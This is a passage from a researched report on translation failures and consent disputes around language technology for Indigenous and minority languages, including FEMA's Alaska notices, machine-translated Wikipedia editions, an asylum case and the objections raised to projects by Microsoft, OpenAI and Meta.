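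Iñupiaq is written in a version of the Latin alphabet, but one brochure labelled as Iñupiaq used the syllabic characters of Inuktitut, a language of northern Canada. Two Inuktitut speakers in Canada couldn't read it either. People who knew no Arctic language could see that something was wrong. Tom Kempton of FEMA told KYUK that the translations had looked strange from the beginning, and described the Iñupiaq ones as "hieroglyphic". FEMA still sent translations to at least two radio stations and two newspapers. In October, congressional staff picked up the faulty Iñupiaq version at the Alaska Federation of Natives convention, the largest annual gathering of Alaska Natives. After they complained, the agency took the documents off its website and hired a company in Alaska.

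FEMA and its contractor have given different figures for the cost of the translations. FEMA told KYUK that it had paid $27,800. Caroline Lee, the chief executive of Accent on Languages, told the Associated Press that the company would refund the $5,116 it had received for the work. The company held a larger contract with the Department of Homeland Security, FEMA's parent department, so the two sums may cover different jobs, but neither report explains the difference.

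FEMA also said nobody lost aid because of the errors. A state official, Jeremy Zidek, said they had caused no delays, since people could register in person, online or by phone. Holton noted that many residents are bilingual and could struggle through the English. These are good reasons to think few people lost money. But FEMA would have no record of anyone who gave up on an unreadable notice and never applied, so its statement can account only for people who applied.

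Speakers talked more about the insult. Sweeney's mother had been beaten at school for speaking her language, and Sam Berlin, who presents a weekly KYUK programme in Yugtun, remembered when the federal government forbade Native people to speak theirs. Jimmie told the magazine High Country News that the notices made her think somebody assumed "nobody spoke or understood our language anymore".

Lee apologised but didn't answer Thiessen's question about how the errors had happened. KYUK found that the company had no record of work in Alaska's Indigenous languages, although its website advertised its recent services there. No report shows that a machine produced the text. A person could have pasted the phrases together by hand, which would fit Holton's description at least as well as a translation program would. The case is therefore strong evidence that an agency needs somebody who can read what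 it publishes, but it is very weak evidence about translation software.

In September 2023, the civil rights office at the Department of Homeland Security told FEMA's leaders that it was investigating whether the agency had systemic problems in working with Alaska's Indigenous communities and whether it had broken any law or its own policies, according to KYUK's *FEMA under civil rights investigation after ‘unintelligible’ disaster relief application information*. Lee said that Accent on Languages had overhauled how it vets translators. KYUK also searched a federal spending database and found that FEMA had opened nearly $480,000 in other contracts with the company since September 2022, despite saying in January 2023 that the two no longer worked together. It is unclear how much of that money FEMA has paid.

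FEMA told High Country News that it now uses only vendors in Alaska for Alaska Native languages and requires a second quality review of every translation. Whether a person or a machine wrote the Merbok notices, a second review would have stopped them if the reviewer could read the language.

The remains of another storm, Typhoon Halong, displaced more than 1,500 people in the same region in October 2025. Prisma International, a Minneapolis company that has contracted with FEMA more than 30 times, then advertised for Yup'ik and Iñupiaq translators to work with a computer-assisted translation tool. Some of these tools draft whole translations, while others only show translators how they rendered a similar sentence before. Prisma's website promotes combining AI with human expertise, but clients can choose human translators alone. KYUK's *Halong highlights questions around use of AI for translating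 Indigenous languages* reports that FEMA wouldn't say whether it planned to use Prisma in Alaska and was less open about AI than about its other reforms. Jimmie, whom Prisma had contacted, doubted that AI could cope with Yup'ik, because a translator has to know the subject to put a word together. Nobody has reported a faulty Halong notice.

### Wikipedia editions without readers

Volunteers write and correct each language's edition of Wikipedia, and bad text stays up until one of them removes it. Some editions have almost no fluent editors.

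Eurac Research's *Greenland* reports that people who didn't speak Greenlandic had filled much of the Greenlandic Wikipedia with machine translation. The results included grammatical errors, meaningless words and absurd claims. Kenneth Wehr, who tried to rescue the site, found that many pages looked plausible only to outsiders. Greenlandic, or Kalaallisut, is an official language with schools and broadcasters, so a lack of speakers doesn't explain what happened. *Greenland* draws on journalist Jacob Judah's September 2025 investigation in MIT Technology Review, which also covered editions in Inuktitut, Hawaiian and Fulfulde, a West African language.

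On 12 September 2025, Wikimedia's Language Committee, which decides whether editions open or close, accepted a proposal to close the Greenlandic Wikipedia. *Closure of Greenlandic Wikipedia* gives the reasons. In two decades, only one or two Greenlanders had contributed. Most articles were short or unintelligible. Experimental Greenlandic translation programs had produced some of the nonsense, and newer tools such as Google Translate had added more. The one active administrator, who had studied Greenlandic academically, had to find and delete it. The committee concluded that the edition risked harming the language and moved any usable content to the Incubator, where Wikimedia keeps trial editions.

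The committee also mentioned that people in Greenland seemed to dislike the project. Speakers, then, had never joined the encyclopedia, so machine translation didn't drive them away. The software allowed other people to write it in their place.

The Scots edition shows that people can do the same damage without software. In August 2020, a Reddit user discovered that an American teenager who didn't speak Scots had written many of its articles over most of a decade. Later counts put the total at about 23,000, roughly a third of the edition. Rivero (2020), in *How a Scots Wikipedia scandal highlighted AI’s data problem*, describes the articles as English "with a put-on Scottish accent", without Scots grammar or vocabulary.

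Readers had complained about Scots Wikipedia long before. In 2008, the literary editor of *Scotland on Sunday* called it a parody at worst, and a Wikipedia editor later proposed closing it, believing it was a practical joke. But some critics thought Scots wasn't a proper language, and a Conservative politician called the site a cheap attempt at creating one. Complaints about the writing were easy to confuse with contempt for the language, and defenders of Scots had reason to discount both. It took somebody who knew Scots and looked into who had written the pages to tell the two apart.

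Within days, 74 people, including Scots speakers, had joined a group to repair the edition and arranged a first editing session. They and other Wikipedia editors deleted most of the teenager's articles, and the edition has shrunk from about 55,000 articles in 2018 to about 34,000 now.

Wikipedia editions with many active editors catch such problems sooner. 404 Media's *AI Translations Are Adding ‘Hallucinations’ to Wikipedia Articles* reports that a non-profit, the Open Knowledge Association, paid contractors to translate articles into English with chatbots. Ilyas Lebleu, an editor, checked a draft about a French noble family and found that it cited a book page that didn't mention the family. To avoid picking only bad translations, Lebleu then checked the first few on a list and found more errors. Editors agreed to block any contractor who committed another offence after four warnings within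 six months, and to let others delete the blocked contractor's work. The association added a second AI model to check drafts, alongside human review. The Greenlandic edition had one administrator to deal with similar errors.

### How bad pages become training data

Wikipedia's errors matter beyond the site because developers train language models on it. For many small languages, it is one of the few public collections of text. David Yarowsky, a computer scientist at Johns Hopkins University, told Rivero that the usual trouble isn't a misguided teenager but editors who fill an edition with machine translation that no fluent speaker has corrected. The errors can then feed on themselves:

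1. Somebody fills an edition with the output of a weak translation program.
2. Developers collect the pages as examples of the language, often without reading them.
3. The next program learns the errors as if they were part of the language.
4. People use that program to write more pages.

Yarowsky compared the result to an echo chamber. Jeanna Matthews, a computer scientist at Clarkson University, added that developers also test programs on Wikipedia text, so the tests can contain the same errors.

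Bad Wikipedia pages can also cause errors in text collected from elsewhere. Developers trained the language identifier in the tool CCNet on Wikipedia, and others have used CCNet to sort Common Crawl, a vast archive of web pages, by language. Some quality filters keep the web pages that most resemble Wikipedia. A Wikipedia edition full of nonsense could therefore lead such tools to keep similar nonsense from other sites and discard genuine text.

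*How Good is Your Wikipedia?* (Tatariya, Kulmizev and colleagues, 2024) provides the best evidence on how much poor text these editions contain. The researchers cleaned every edition except the English one with methods that developers normally use on raw web pages. They deleted characters from scripts that the language doesn't officially use, then articles with identical text, then near-copies. They counted an article as a near-copy if its Jaccard similarity to another article was above 0.85. Jaccard similarity is the number of text fragments two articles share divided by the number of distinct fragments in the two together.

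The cleaning removed 29 per cent of all articles and 12 per cent of all characters. Most of the removed material was near-copies, and some very large editions consisted mainly of them.

| Edition | Articles before cleaning | Share removed as near-copies |
|---|---|---|
| Cebuano (Philippines) | 6.1 million | 80% |
| Swedish | 2.6 million | 47% |
| Dutch | 2.1 million | 35% |
| Vietnamese | 1.3 million | 58% |

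Cebuano has the second-largest Wikipedia, after English, and a single bot wrote nearly all of it. In the smaller Yorùbá edition, almost 60 per cent of the 33,819 articles were removed as exact copies, many of them consisting only of the word for "Reference". In the Dagbani edition, from Ghana, 48 pages about different places had the same text. Most of the Assamese article on Alexander Fleming, who discovered penicillin, was in English.

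Tatariya and colleagues then tested whether the discarded text was useful. For 50 languages, they trained one small model on the full edition and another on the cleaned one, and compared how well the two sorted sentences by topic. Most scores moved by less than 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, so most of the discarded text had added almost nothing to the models' performance. Models trained on the same number of random articles did worse on average than those trained on the cleaned edition, so the cleaning had mostly removed the right pages.

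The Cebuano model improved by 12 per cent after cleaning. Acehnese, a language of Indonesia, had only 13,000 articles before cleaning and lost more than half of them, and its model's score fell by 0.12. Tatariya and colleagues also took XLM-R, a larger model already trained on many languages, and continued its training on the Acehnese text. This time the cleaned text gave a score 0.08 higher than the uncleaned text. On a reading comprehension test, models for all but one of the languages did better with cleaned text.

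These experiments show that poor pages can make a model worse, which supports part of the argument about the loop, but they don't isolate the effect of machine translation. The cleaning catches copied text and foreign scripts, and a bot's template may be grammatical. A garbled machine translation would pass every step if it were unique and in the right alphabet. This makes it hard to interpret the finding that 113 of the languages with the least data kept nearly all their text. Tatariya and colleagues take it as a sign of dedicated moderators, and in some cases it probably is, but no speakers read the articles. The researchers acknowledge that machine-translated text in small languages is hard to detect without human evaluation.

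The models also only sorted text and answered questions about it, and didn't write any. A direct test would be to train two translation programs, one with and one without the pages that speakers had identified as machine translation, and have speakers compare the output. No such comparison has settled how much the loop harms these languages. The individual steps in the loop are better documented. Developers do train on these editions, and if the Hausa translators used Google Translate for FLORES, as suspected, then machine output has reached a standard test set too. Yarowsky's remedy was for speakers to write and post a great deal in their own language, which assumes they have the time and want to.

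### A pronoun in an asylum claim

In 2020, Uma Mirkhail, who translates Afghan languages for asylum seekers, worked with a Pashto-speaking woman whose asylum claim a US judge had rejected over a discrepancy. The woman had said in interviews that she went through a particular event alone, but her written application seemed to mention other people who were with her. Mirkhail went through the documents and found that an automated translation tool had changed "I" to "we".

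This account comes from Rest of World's *AI translation is jeopardizing Afghan asylum claims* (2023). A wrong pronoun, like a dropped "not", barely changes an automatic score. The tool's error did harm because asylum officials compare an applicant's statements and treat inconsistency as a sign of lying. Ariel Koren, who founded Mirkhail's organisation, Respond Crisis Translation, said that small technicalities in applications are frequently held against applicants.

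The evidence is one translator's account of one unnamed client. Rest of World doesn't identify the tool or the court, and nobody else has published the documents, so outsiders can't tell whether the judge had other reasons. Respond Crisis Translation's *AI Machine Translation Jeopardizing Afghan Asylum Claims* attributes the rejection of at least one Afghan claim "in the past year" to machine translation. That statement quotes from the 2023 coverage, so it may refer to a different case or misdate this one. The group also complains that AI takes translators' jobs, so it has an interest in the argument. Still, Mirkhail described a specific and plausible error that anyone with both documents could check.

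Muhammed Yaseen, another translator with the group, told Rest of World that he would expect at least 40 per cent of decisions on Afghan applications to be wrong if people relied on machine translation. He based this forecast on tools he had tried, which couldn't translate some Dari words for relatives or some military ranks. Ranks can be vital to the claim of a soldier who fought alongside US forces. Later in 2023, a Thomson Reuters Foundation report in the Taipei Times (2023) also gave a 40 per cent estimate for Afghan cases from a translator with the group. Both figures need caution because nobody has published a sample of cases behind either.

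The same report describes a woman whose lawyers missed a crucial detail in her account of domestic abuse because their translation app kept breaking down and they ran out of time. A more accurate model wouldn't have helped.

Nobody knows how many asylum claims pass through machine translation. Rest of World cites a 2019 ProPublica report that US immigration officers were instructed to use Google Translate when vetting asylum applicants' social media accounts. Several large translation companies have contracts with US immigration agencies and advertise machine translation, but each agency decides whether to use it. In March 2023, OpenAI changed its rules to forbid using ChatGPT for high-risk government decisions, including those on asylum. Most of this evidence is several years old, and translation tools have improved since.

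Translation errors in an asylum case can easily go unnoticed, because the applicant may not read English and the lawyer and judge probably don't read Pashto. The Star's *AI's 'insane' translation mistakes endanger US asylum cases* (2023) quotes a researcher who warned that when a person speaks only one language, the chance of an error going uncaught is "really, really high". An error made in public is more likely to be corrected. In April 2023, the German embassy to Afghanistan posted a message in Pashto about the Taliban's ban on women working, then deleted it after Pashto speakers ridiculed it, some saying that not one sentence was legible. It isn't known whether a machine wrote the message. Thousands of people could read it, whereas an asylum file may have no reader who knows both languages.

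Organisations that help refugees disagree about whether to use machine translation. The Refugee Translation Project in New York uses only human translators. Tarjimly, which connects refugees with volunteer translators, accepts machine translation if a person reviews it. Tarjimly's requests for Afghan languages rose fourfold in 2022, and banning the software wouldn't supply more translators. Reviewing a translation takes less time than translating from scratch, but a reviewer who checks only whether the English reads well would have missed the pronoun error.

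### What nobody has counted

In Alaska, on Wikipedia and in the asylum case, nobody who could read both the original and the translation checked the text before other people relied on it. The causes varied. Machine translation caused the pronoun error and much of the Greenlandic nonsense, a teenager wrote the Scots articles, and Accent on Languages hasn't explained how its notices went wrong. Better software would have prevented some of these failures, but a competent reader could have caught all of them, although in the asylum case this would have required comparing the two texts line by line.

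Each failure also came to light partly through luck. KYUK happened to employ a Yup'ik translator, a Reddit user looked into who had written the Scots edition, and the Pashto speaker reached Mirkhail after the judge had ruled. Similar failures are less likely to be reported when a community has no radio station or an applicant has no second translator. The known cases may be a small part of the total or most of it.

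Counting such failures would require speakers to read a random sample of the translations an agency has issued, much as Kreutzer and colleagues had volunteers read 100 lines from each web corpus. Nobody has done this for government notices or asylum files. FEMA could start with the translated documents it has already paid for.

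## How have communities responded to language tools made without them?

The Yup'ik speakers who complained about FEMA's notices wanted text they could read, and a competent translator would have resolved most of their complaints. In other disputes, the software worked or nobody had tried it yet, and people still objected. They wrote to Bill Gates, went to court, refused to sell recordings and, in one case, banished an organisation from a reservation. Most of the evidence comes from letters, statements and interviews with leaders, so it reflects the views of organised objectors better than those of most speakers.

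### Windows in Mapudungun

In November 2003, Microsoft and the Chilean government agreed to produce a version of Windows XP in Mapudungun, the language of the Mapuche people. About 400,000 people speak it, mostly in southern Chile. Microsoft's partners were the education ministry, the Universidad de La Frontera and CONADI, the state agency for Indigenous development. According to Notife's *El líder de los mapuches no quiere que Windows sea traducido*, linguists, Mapuche speakers and native transcribers were translating 150,000 terms. Native speakers were therefore involved in making this software long before its release.

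On 12 August 2005, traditional Mapuche authorities met at Cerro Ñielol, a historic site, and wrote to Gates. Mapuche.nl's *Mapuche letter to Bill Gates (Microsoft)* (2005) gives the text in English. They argued as follows:

1. Mapudungun is part of the Mapuche people's heritage, and their right to self-determination makes them its custodians.
2. Outsiders may use or manage that heritage only with the people's free, prior and informed consent. A United Nations Special Rapporteur had called consent "an essential precondition" of such agreements in 1995.
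3. The ministry, CONADI and the university had given themselves the right to manage the language.
4. The agreement therefore violated Mapuche rights, even if Microsoft meant well.

The signatories accepted that Microsoft meant well. They asked it to revise the agreement and offered to talk. They also expected the project to benefit people with computers more than Mapuche communities, whose children still had no adequate schooling in their own language.

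The dispute was partly about spelling, as it had been in Guatemala. CONADI had approved a single alphabet, Azümchefe, in 2003. Aucán Huilcamán, the most prominent objector, preferred an older alphabet, Ranguileo, which he considered closer to the original language and free of political interests. Desiderio Catriquir, a researcher at the Catholic University of Temuco, thought CONADI had acted hastily and that Azümchefe didn't represent the sounds of the language well. Doyle (2009), in *Políticas tecnológicas y diversidad cultural*, added that Mapuche communities speak the language in about twenty ways, and that building one alphabet into Windows would give that alphabet priority over the others.

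Microsoft released the software at the end of October 2006, according to *El romance entre tecnología y lenguas originarias* (Zapata, 2006). Mapuche leaders took the matter to court the next month, but reports of what happened there conflict. In the full text of *Chilean Mapuches in language row with Microsoft* (Long, 2006), a Reuters story that Ahni reposted on the website Intercontinental Cry, a judge in the city of Temuco sent the case to Santiago. OhmyNews reported that the Temuco appeals court agreed to hear it. Neither account gives a verdict. Microsoft declined to comment while the case was open, and Gates had not answered the letter.

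Some people involved with the language saw value in the project. José Calfuqueo, who ran CONADI's culture and education department, expected it to help revitalise the language. Eliseo Cañulef, a linguist who was preparing material for the translation, called such tools useful and valid for the Mapuche people and wanted to leave the choice of a single standard to later generations. Huilcamán was running for president of Chile when he first threatened to sue, so he had a reason to seek attention. The letter carries seven names, most of them leaders of particular communities. None of this weakens the complaint that Microsoft and the government left those leaders out, but it makes it impossible to say how most of the 400,000 speakers felt.

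Doyle objected that anyone who wanted to use the program would have to pay Microsoft for a licence, and that this would privatise digital writing in Mapudungun. Zapata expected the translation to be a free download, as the Quechua version was. Both could be right, because even a free translation of the menus is useless without a copy of Windows.

Reuters also noted that Microsoft had already translated Windows into Mohawk, Quechua and Inuktitut without such vocal opposition. The product was much the same each time, so the Mapuche probably objected more strongly because of how the agreement came about and because of their relations with the Chilean state, with which they were in conflict over land.

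### Māori recordings and OpenAI's Whisper

Te Hiku Media is a charitable broadcaster and technology organisation that belongs to five iwi, or tribes, in the far north of New Zealand. It built a speech recogniser from recordings it had gathered of te reo Māori, the Māori language. Large technology companies then tried to buy the rights to the data, but Te Hiku refused, as Gazibara recounts in *Big Tech threatens Maori language rights*. Peter-Lucas Jones, one of Te Hiku's leaders, pointed out that Māori grandparents had been beaten for speaking the language and that companies now wanted to "sell our language back to us as a service".

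Te Hiku is willing to share recordings under its own Kaitiakitanga licence, and it has accepted similar conditions from others. RNZ's *Media collaboration to develop Māori language tools* (2024) sets out the terms on which RNZ, New Zealand's public broadcaster, gave Te Hiku access to its archive. Nobody would make money from the access, RNZ would supply only material it had already broadcast, Te Hiku would use it only for agreed purposes, and a review would check how the tools handled dialects and old names. Te Hiku's quarrel with the companies was therefore about the terms of sharing and who set them.

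In September 2022, OpenAI released Whisper, a speech recogniser trained on 680,000 hours of audio from the web. *Indigenous groups in NZ, US fear colonisation as AI learns languages* (Chandran, 2023) reports that 1,381 of those hours were in te reo Māori. That is about 0.2 per cent of the total, but more than a hundred times the ten-hour threshold below which Meta's researchers class a language as low-resource for speech. Te Hiku's language technology team responded in *OpenAI’s Whisper is another case study in Colonisation* (Mahelona, Leoni and colleagues, 2023). They called a single model for many languages ground-breaking, but asked where OpenAI had got its Indigenous data, who had given it access, and who had given it the right to build something from the data and publish the result. The programmer Simon Willison quoted the question on his blog and called the perspective "really interesting".

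Jones's complaint about selling the language back doesn't fully apply to Whisper, because OpenAI gave the model away. But the question Mahelona and colleagues asked remains. If OpenAI had no right to the recordings, it had no right to give away a model made from them, and anybody can now build a paid product on that model.

Jones has also criticised the quality of language tools. In a report on Scoop, he argued for judging them by Māori standards instead of global benchmarks set by people without expertise in the language. He thought that knowingly harming a language could be worse than doing nothing. The argument over consent does not depend on whether Te Hiku's own recogniser is more accurate.

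Some Māori think this criticism is selective. Taiuru, who writes about Māori and digital technology, argues that Māori are perhaps the worst offenders at commercialising the language. His examples include an online dictionary that charges users, and Māori terms that people created for Android phones and Samsung printers but didn't share. He adds that nobody speaks out until a Māori-owned business is under threat. Te Hiku makes language tools and could lose business to free competitors, which is a reason to look closely at its claims about quality. But someone with no competing product could also ask where OpenAI got the recordings.

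### A dispute over Lakota textbooks

In 2022, the council of the Standing Rock Sioux Tribe, in North and South Dakota, voted to banish the Lakota Language Consortium from its reservation. Over many years, the consortium, a non-profit that outsiders helped to found, had recorded Lakota elders and used what they taught to make dictionaries, textbooks and other materials, which it copyrighted and sold. Ray Taken Alive, a Lakota teacher whose grandmother was among the elders it recorded, led the campaign against it.

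This dispute resembles the one between Te Hiku and the companies, though software was only a small part of it. Elders had willingly helped make the materials, and schools used them. The objection was that an outside organisation ended up owning what the elders had shared and charged the elders' community for it. Asking permission at the start doesn't settle who will own the result, and a family may object years after a speaker has agreed to a recording.

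### Meta and the Bible readers

In a June 2026 statement, Pine, the First Peoples' Cultural Council and the Endangered Languages Project accused Meta of building synthetic voices for four Indigenous languages in Canada from recordings scraped from Faith Comes By Hearing, which distributes audio Bibles. They believe this broke the organisation's terms of use. They also say Meta released the voices without the knowledge or permission of the people who made the recordings.

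Meta's own paper, *Scaling Speech Technology to 1,000+ Languages* (Pratap, Tjandra and colleagues, 2023), confirms much of this. The researchers downloaded readings of the New Testament from Faith Comes By Hearing and two other sources, and built synthetic voices for 1,107 languages. Most of the recordings have a single reader, which they note makes them well suited to speech synthesis, and where a language had several recordings they generally picked one. The synthetic voice for many languages is therefore modelled on one person. Their account of where the data came from doesn't mention a licence or permission.

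Pine and the two organisations go too far in saying that Meta's researchers "reported" consulting no Indigenous communities or speakers. The paper's sections on data, speech synthesis and ethics contain no such admission, and the section number the statement cites seems to refer to a different paper that it links to alongside Meta's. Native speakers, including one of Mongolian, helped Pratap and colleagues check whether Meta's speech recogniser produced too many religious words, though the team couldn't find speakers for most of its languages. The team also consulted Christian ethicists, who concluded that most Christians wouldn't consider the New Testament too sacred to use in machine learning. The main charge against the researchers is that they didn't ask the people who read the text aloud for permission to use their voices, and they don't report doing so.

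The tests of the voices left out speakers too. Pratap and colleagues tested intelligibility by having a recogniser transcribe the speech, and for 945 of the 1,107 voices the transcripts had no more than one error in twenty characters. But the recognisers had learned from the same Bible recordings as the voices. People rated how natural the speech sounded in 61 languages, but only the English raters had to know the language. Meta therefore couldn't learn from these tests whether a language's speakers would find its voice excellent or embarrassing.

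The statement includes no reply from Meta, but Pratap and colleagues gave their reasons for the project in their paper. They wrote that most of the world's languages lack speech technology, that many of these languages may disappear this century, and that the lack of technology may be contributing to the loss. They could also point to an earlier project that had made synthetic voices for 699 languages from similar recordings. That precedent explains why the method seemed normal to researchers, but critics dispute whether it should have.

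Keren and colleagues described how Meta later paid native speakers for new recordings, though there is no evidence that criticism of Whisper or of the Bible voices led to this. Meta still released the results for anyone to download. Pine and the two organisations oppose open release without the clear agreement of the community's language authority, meaning a person or body that the community recognises as entitled to decide about its language.

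Their statement lists FEMA's garbled notices among the harms of AI, but their belief that a machine translated the notices is unproven.

### Objections to tools that are still arriving

In September 2026, three critics discussed a study by Microsoft and the Inter-American Development Bank of how well AI handles Indigenous American languages. Keoni Mahelona, the chief technology officer of Te Hiku and an author of the Whisper article, joined the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna on their podcast, Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000. In the episode, *Big Tech Colon-AI-lism* (2026), they contrasted the solutions large companies bring with research that starts from the expertise, cultural norms and goals of Indigenous communities. The study only measures performance, but companies use such measurements to decide what to build, and researchers choose what to measure before any speaker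 sees a product.

New Zealand's Deaf community has warned about AI that produces sign language, as Dalton-Reedy (2026) reported in *Tāngata Turi raise alarms over AI risks to New Zealand Sign Language*. About 25,000 people use New Zealand Sign Language. Schools suppressed it for decades, and it became an official language in 2006. Catherine Greenwood, who chairs the government-recognised board for the language, worried that wrong signs could do serious harm in a hospital or a court. Rāhera Turner, who chairs a Māori Deaf advisory group, had seen AI-generated signing and found that it looked unnatural and included invented signs.

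Greenwood also asked what would happen to Deaf people who earn their living by teaching the language if an animated figure took over. The board added that people who sign in public haven't thereby agreed to let anyone train AI on their image or movements. This problem is especially hard to avoid with sign language, because a video of someone signing shows their face. Still, the board and both women saw potential benefits or were willing to work with developers. Turner demanded that developers ask Deaf people to lead.

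Some Indigenous activists in Mexico want their communities to decide on language tools before anyone builds them. AIthropology Lab's *A language is not an event* (2026) brings several of them together in response to a UNESCO discussion of AI and living heritage, in which UNESCO had asked how communities took part in designing existing applications. Yásnaya Elena Aguilar Gil, an Ayuujk linguist from Oaxaca, has asked whether Indigenous languages need AI at all, given the water, energy and minerals it uses, and thinks communities should answer that themselves. Marco Martínez, an Ayuujk activist, sees no point in having a language in an AI system "if the code does not belong to us". He thinks people neglect passing a language on to children because they wrongly assume that teaching it to a machine revives it.

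Aguilar Gil doesn't want Indigenous languages kept away from technology. She complains that governments encourage storytelling apps in these languages but not systems for health care, the courts or public administration. She has written that in a world where people shared digital technology freely and fairly, nobody would dispute including Indigenous languages in AI, but she opposes handing them to companies under present conditions. She also worries that critics who don't explain this distinction will be dismissed as technophobes. In May 2026, the organisation Rising Voices gathered fifteen digital activists who speak Tsotsil, Tseltal and Ch'ol in Chiapas, in southern Mexico, to discuss whether they wanted to engage with AI and how, a conversation developers rarely hold before they start.

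### Four objections, and which of them better software removes

Most of these complaints amount to one of four objections, and a single protest usually combines several.

| Objection | Example | What would answer it |
|---|---|---|
| The output is wrong | Turner saw AI produce invented signs | A more accurate system that Deaf signers have checked |
| Nobody asked | Meta's researchers report no permission from the Bible readers | Asking beforehand, and again if the use changes |
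| Outsiders profit | The Lakota consortium sold materials based on elders' recordings | Ownership by the community, or a share of the proceeds that it accepts |
| The wrong people decided | Chilean state bodies chose an alphabet and signed the agreement with Microsoft | Leaving the decision to people the community recognises |

Improving the system resolves only the first objection and makes some of the others more serious. Deaf teachers would be more likely to lose their income if animated figures signed as well as they do. If an embarrassingly poor imitation of an elder's voice became perfect, it could deceive the elder's family.

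Consultation answers the complaint that nobody asked, but developers can still ignore what they hear, so it may not answer the fourth objection. Microsoft ran into a different problem in Chile. It worked with the state agency for Indigenous people and with native speakers, but the Mapuche leaders who wrote to Gates didn't accept that either group could speak for their people. A developer in that position has to find out who holds authority before asking permission, and members of the community may disagree about that too. One faction would have been unhappy with the choice of alphabet no matter who made it.

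Paying people for recordings doesn't necessarily resolve the complaint about profit either. Amber Craig, a Māori technologist, expects companies to take Māori data overseas, make money from it and sell it back on the promise of telling Māori about their own knowledge and ancestry. Hill (2026), in *Māori tech expert pushes back against AI’s grab for Indigenous knowledge*, reports that Craig compares this with the surveying and taking of Māori land. She wants Māori to keep the data, which a fee for each recording wouldn't achieve, and is working with the community at Papawai Marae to bring back what others hold and store it on their own land.

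A few complaints fit none of the four kinds. Pine and the two organisations warn that AI's electricity demand can lead to more dams on Indigenous land in Quebec, where much of Canada's AI computing takes place. Aguilar Gil raises a similar question about water and minerals. Communities could raise these complaints about an AI system in any language, and having speakers check the output would not address them.

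### Tools that communities wanted

Protests attract more attention than satisfied users do, so a list of protests may make opposition look more common than it is. Some communities have asked for the same kinds of technology that others rejected.

Aidan Pine, who helped write the accusation against Meta, also makes synthetic voices for Indigenous languages. He was building a tool for Kanien'kéha verbs, after the educator Brian Maracle suggested that technology might help learners, when teachers and students told him they wanted to hear the verb forms. There are hundreds of thousands of forms, far too many for the few fluent speakers to record. Cabin Radio's *Can AI be a tool for Indigenous language revitalization* describes the project that followed at Canada's National Research Council. It covers Kanien'kéha, Plains Cree and SENĆOŦEN, a Vancouver Island language with fewer than five native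 speakers by one school official's count. According to National Research Council Canada's *Speech generation for Indigenous language education*, the aim is to develop a procedure that other communities can follow without the council's experts or money.

A teacher called PENÁĆ recorded his voice in SENĆOŦEN, and a program used the recordings to read out sentences he had never recorded. Colleagues call it "lobot PENÁĆ" instead of "robot PENÁĆ" because SENĆOŦEN has no R. Tye Swallow of the W̱SÁNEĆ school board found the results "quite incredible" but worried that somebody could make an elder's voice say something nasty. When Cabin Radio spoke to him, the school board was still discussing the technology with the community and hadn't put it in classrooms.

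The comparison with Meta is unusually direct because both projects made synthetic voices for Indigenous languages in Canada. In Pine's project, a teacher chose to lend his voice, and the communities keep their data and the technology. The readers whose voices Meta used had recorded scripture and weren't asked about any other use of their recordings. Pine has an obvious interest in favouring his own approach, but the difference in consent doesn't depend on his opinion.

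Microsoft had a better experience in Nunavut, the territory in northern Canada where about 85 per cent of the population is Inuit. In 2021, it added Inuktitut to its translation service after working with the territory's government. Its partner in Chile was also a government, but the Mapuche made up about four per cent of that country's population, and Huilcamán was still asking for Mapudungun to become an official language. In Nunavut, Inuit voters elect most of the legislature, and the law makes their language official. How well a public body can stand in for speakers therefore varies from place to place. Even in Nunavut, the government's support shows that its officials wanted a translator, but not how useful Inuit families find it or whether they trust it with a letter from a doctor.

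People who welcome these tools often have reservations about them. Michelle Wright manages language programmes for the Gwich'in Tribal Council in northern Canada. Gwich'in has about 550 speakers in the country, and Wright told Cabin Radio that "we need to do as much as we can and try different avenues". She thought synthetic speech could help people who live far from Gwich'in territory and have no elder nearby to talk to. But she thought it was best to learn with elders, who teach history and stories along with the words.

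### Whose views these are

Several of these protests have people in common. Mahelona co-wrote the criticism of Whisper, contributed to the June 2026 statement and was the guest on the podcast about the Microsoft study. That doesn't make any of the arguments wrong, but three statements from overlapping groups are weaker evidence of widespread feeling than three from unconnected groups. Many of the objectors also have something at stake, such as an election campaign, a competing tool or a job teaching the language. So do officials who favour a project. Calfuqueo, for example, worked for the agency that had approved the alphabet Microsoft used.

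Besides the leaders' views, Long's Reuters story reported that many Chileans writing on blogs thought it absurd for the Mapuche to claim rights over their language and felt they should be pleased to see it online. But most Chileans don't speak Mapudungun, so these comments don't show what its speakers wanted.

In 2023, Manuel Mager and colleagues interviewed community leaders, teachers and language activists about machine translation of Indigenous languages. They concluded that involving native speakers and community members, to different degrees, was vital to better and more ethical research. The interviewees spend much of their time on their language, so they are likely to have thought about who should control it. Someone who only wants to read a form in their own language may care more about whether the translation is right. In a September 2026 lecture, summarised in Artdaily's *Conference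 explores the digital survival of Indigenous languages* (2026), Mager again argued for community involvement. He said AI could help preserve and teach these languages if communities take part in designing and using the tools, instead of outsiders extracting data from those communities.

In a larger survey in 2024, Verena Blaschke and colleagues asked 327 speakers of German dialects and related regional languages which language tools they would like. Respondents preferred tools that understand dialect, such as voice assistants, to tools that produce it, such as translation programs and spelling checkers. Views varied between groups of respondents. The figures don't apply to Māori or Mapudungun speakers, because the people surveyed can all use a well-resourced standard language as well, and few of them have faced anything like the suppression of those two languages.

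The pattern may still be worth testing elsewhere, because people may be happy for a machine to understand them but dislike hearing it speak as if it were one of them. Protest letters tend not to distinguish between these attitudes. In 2005, Microsoft would have learned more from a survey of this kind among Mapudungun speakers, with a question about who should decide, than it could from CONADI or the seven people who signed the letter.

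## Do speakers have a right to refuse, or only a right to accuracy?

A survey of Mapudungun speakers could have shown Microsoft what the speakers wanted, but not whether the company had to comply. People who depend on translation software plainly have a claim to accurate software. It is harder to say whether they, or someone acting for them, may stop a company from building it. Writers on language technology base their arguments for oversight on harm, self-determination and speakers' knowledge, and these arguments justify different amounts of control.

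### The argument from harm

The simplest argument runs as follows:

1. Developers who don't know a language can't detect some of the serious errors their system makes in it.
2. Those errors harm people who rely on the system, or whom others judge by its output.
3. Speakers could find the errors at a reasonable cost.
4. It is wrong to expose people to serious harm that one could prevent at a reasonable cost.
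5. So it is wrong to release the system before speakers have checked it.

An engineer can accept the accuracy argument for oversight without any view about who owns a language, since the same reasoning applies to bridges and medicines. How much oversight it justifies depends on which errors developers would otherwise miss. They are most likely to miss errors of implied meaning, though better AI judges may catch more of these.

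The harm a translation error does depends on who can see it. Yup'ik speakers could see that FEMA's notices were unreadable, but the Pashto-speaking asylum seeker couldn't see that "I" had become "we". The duty to check is therefore strictest when the people an error would harm can't read both the original and the translation.

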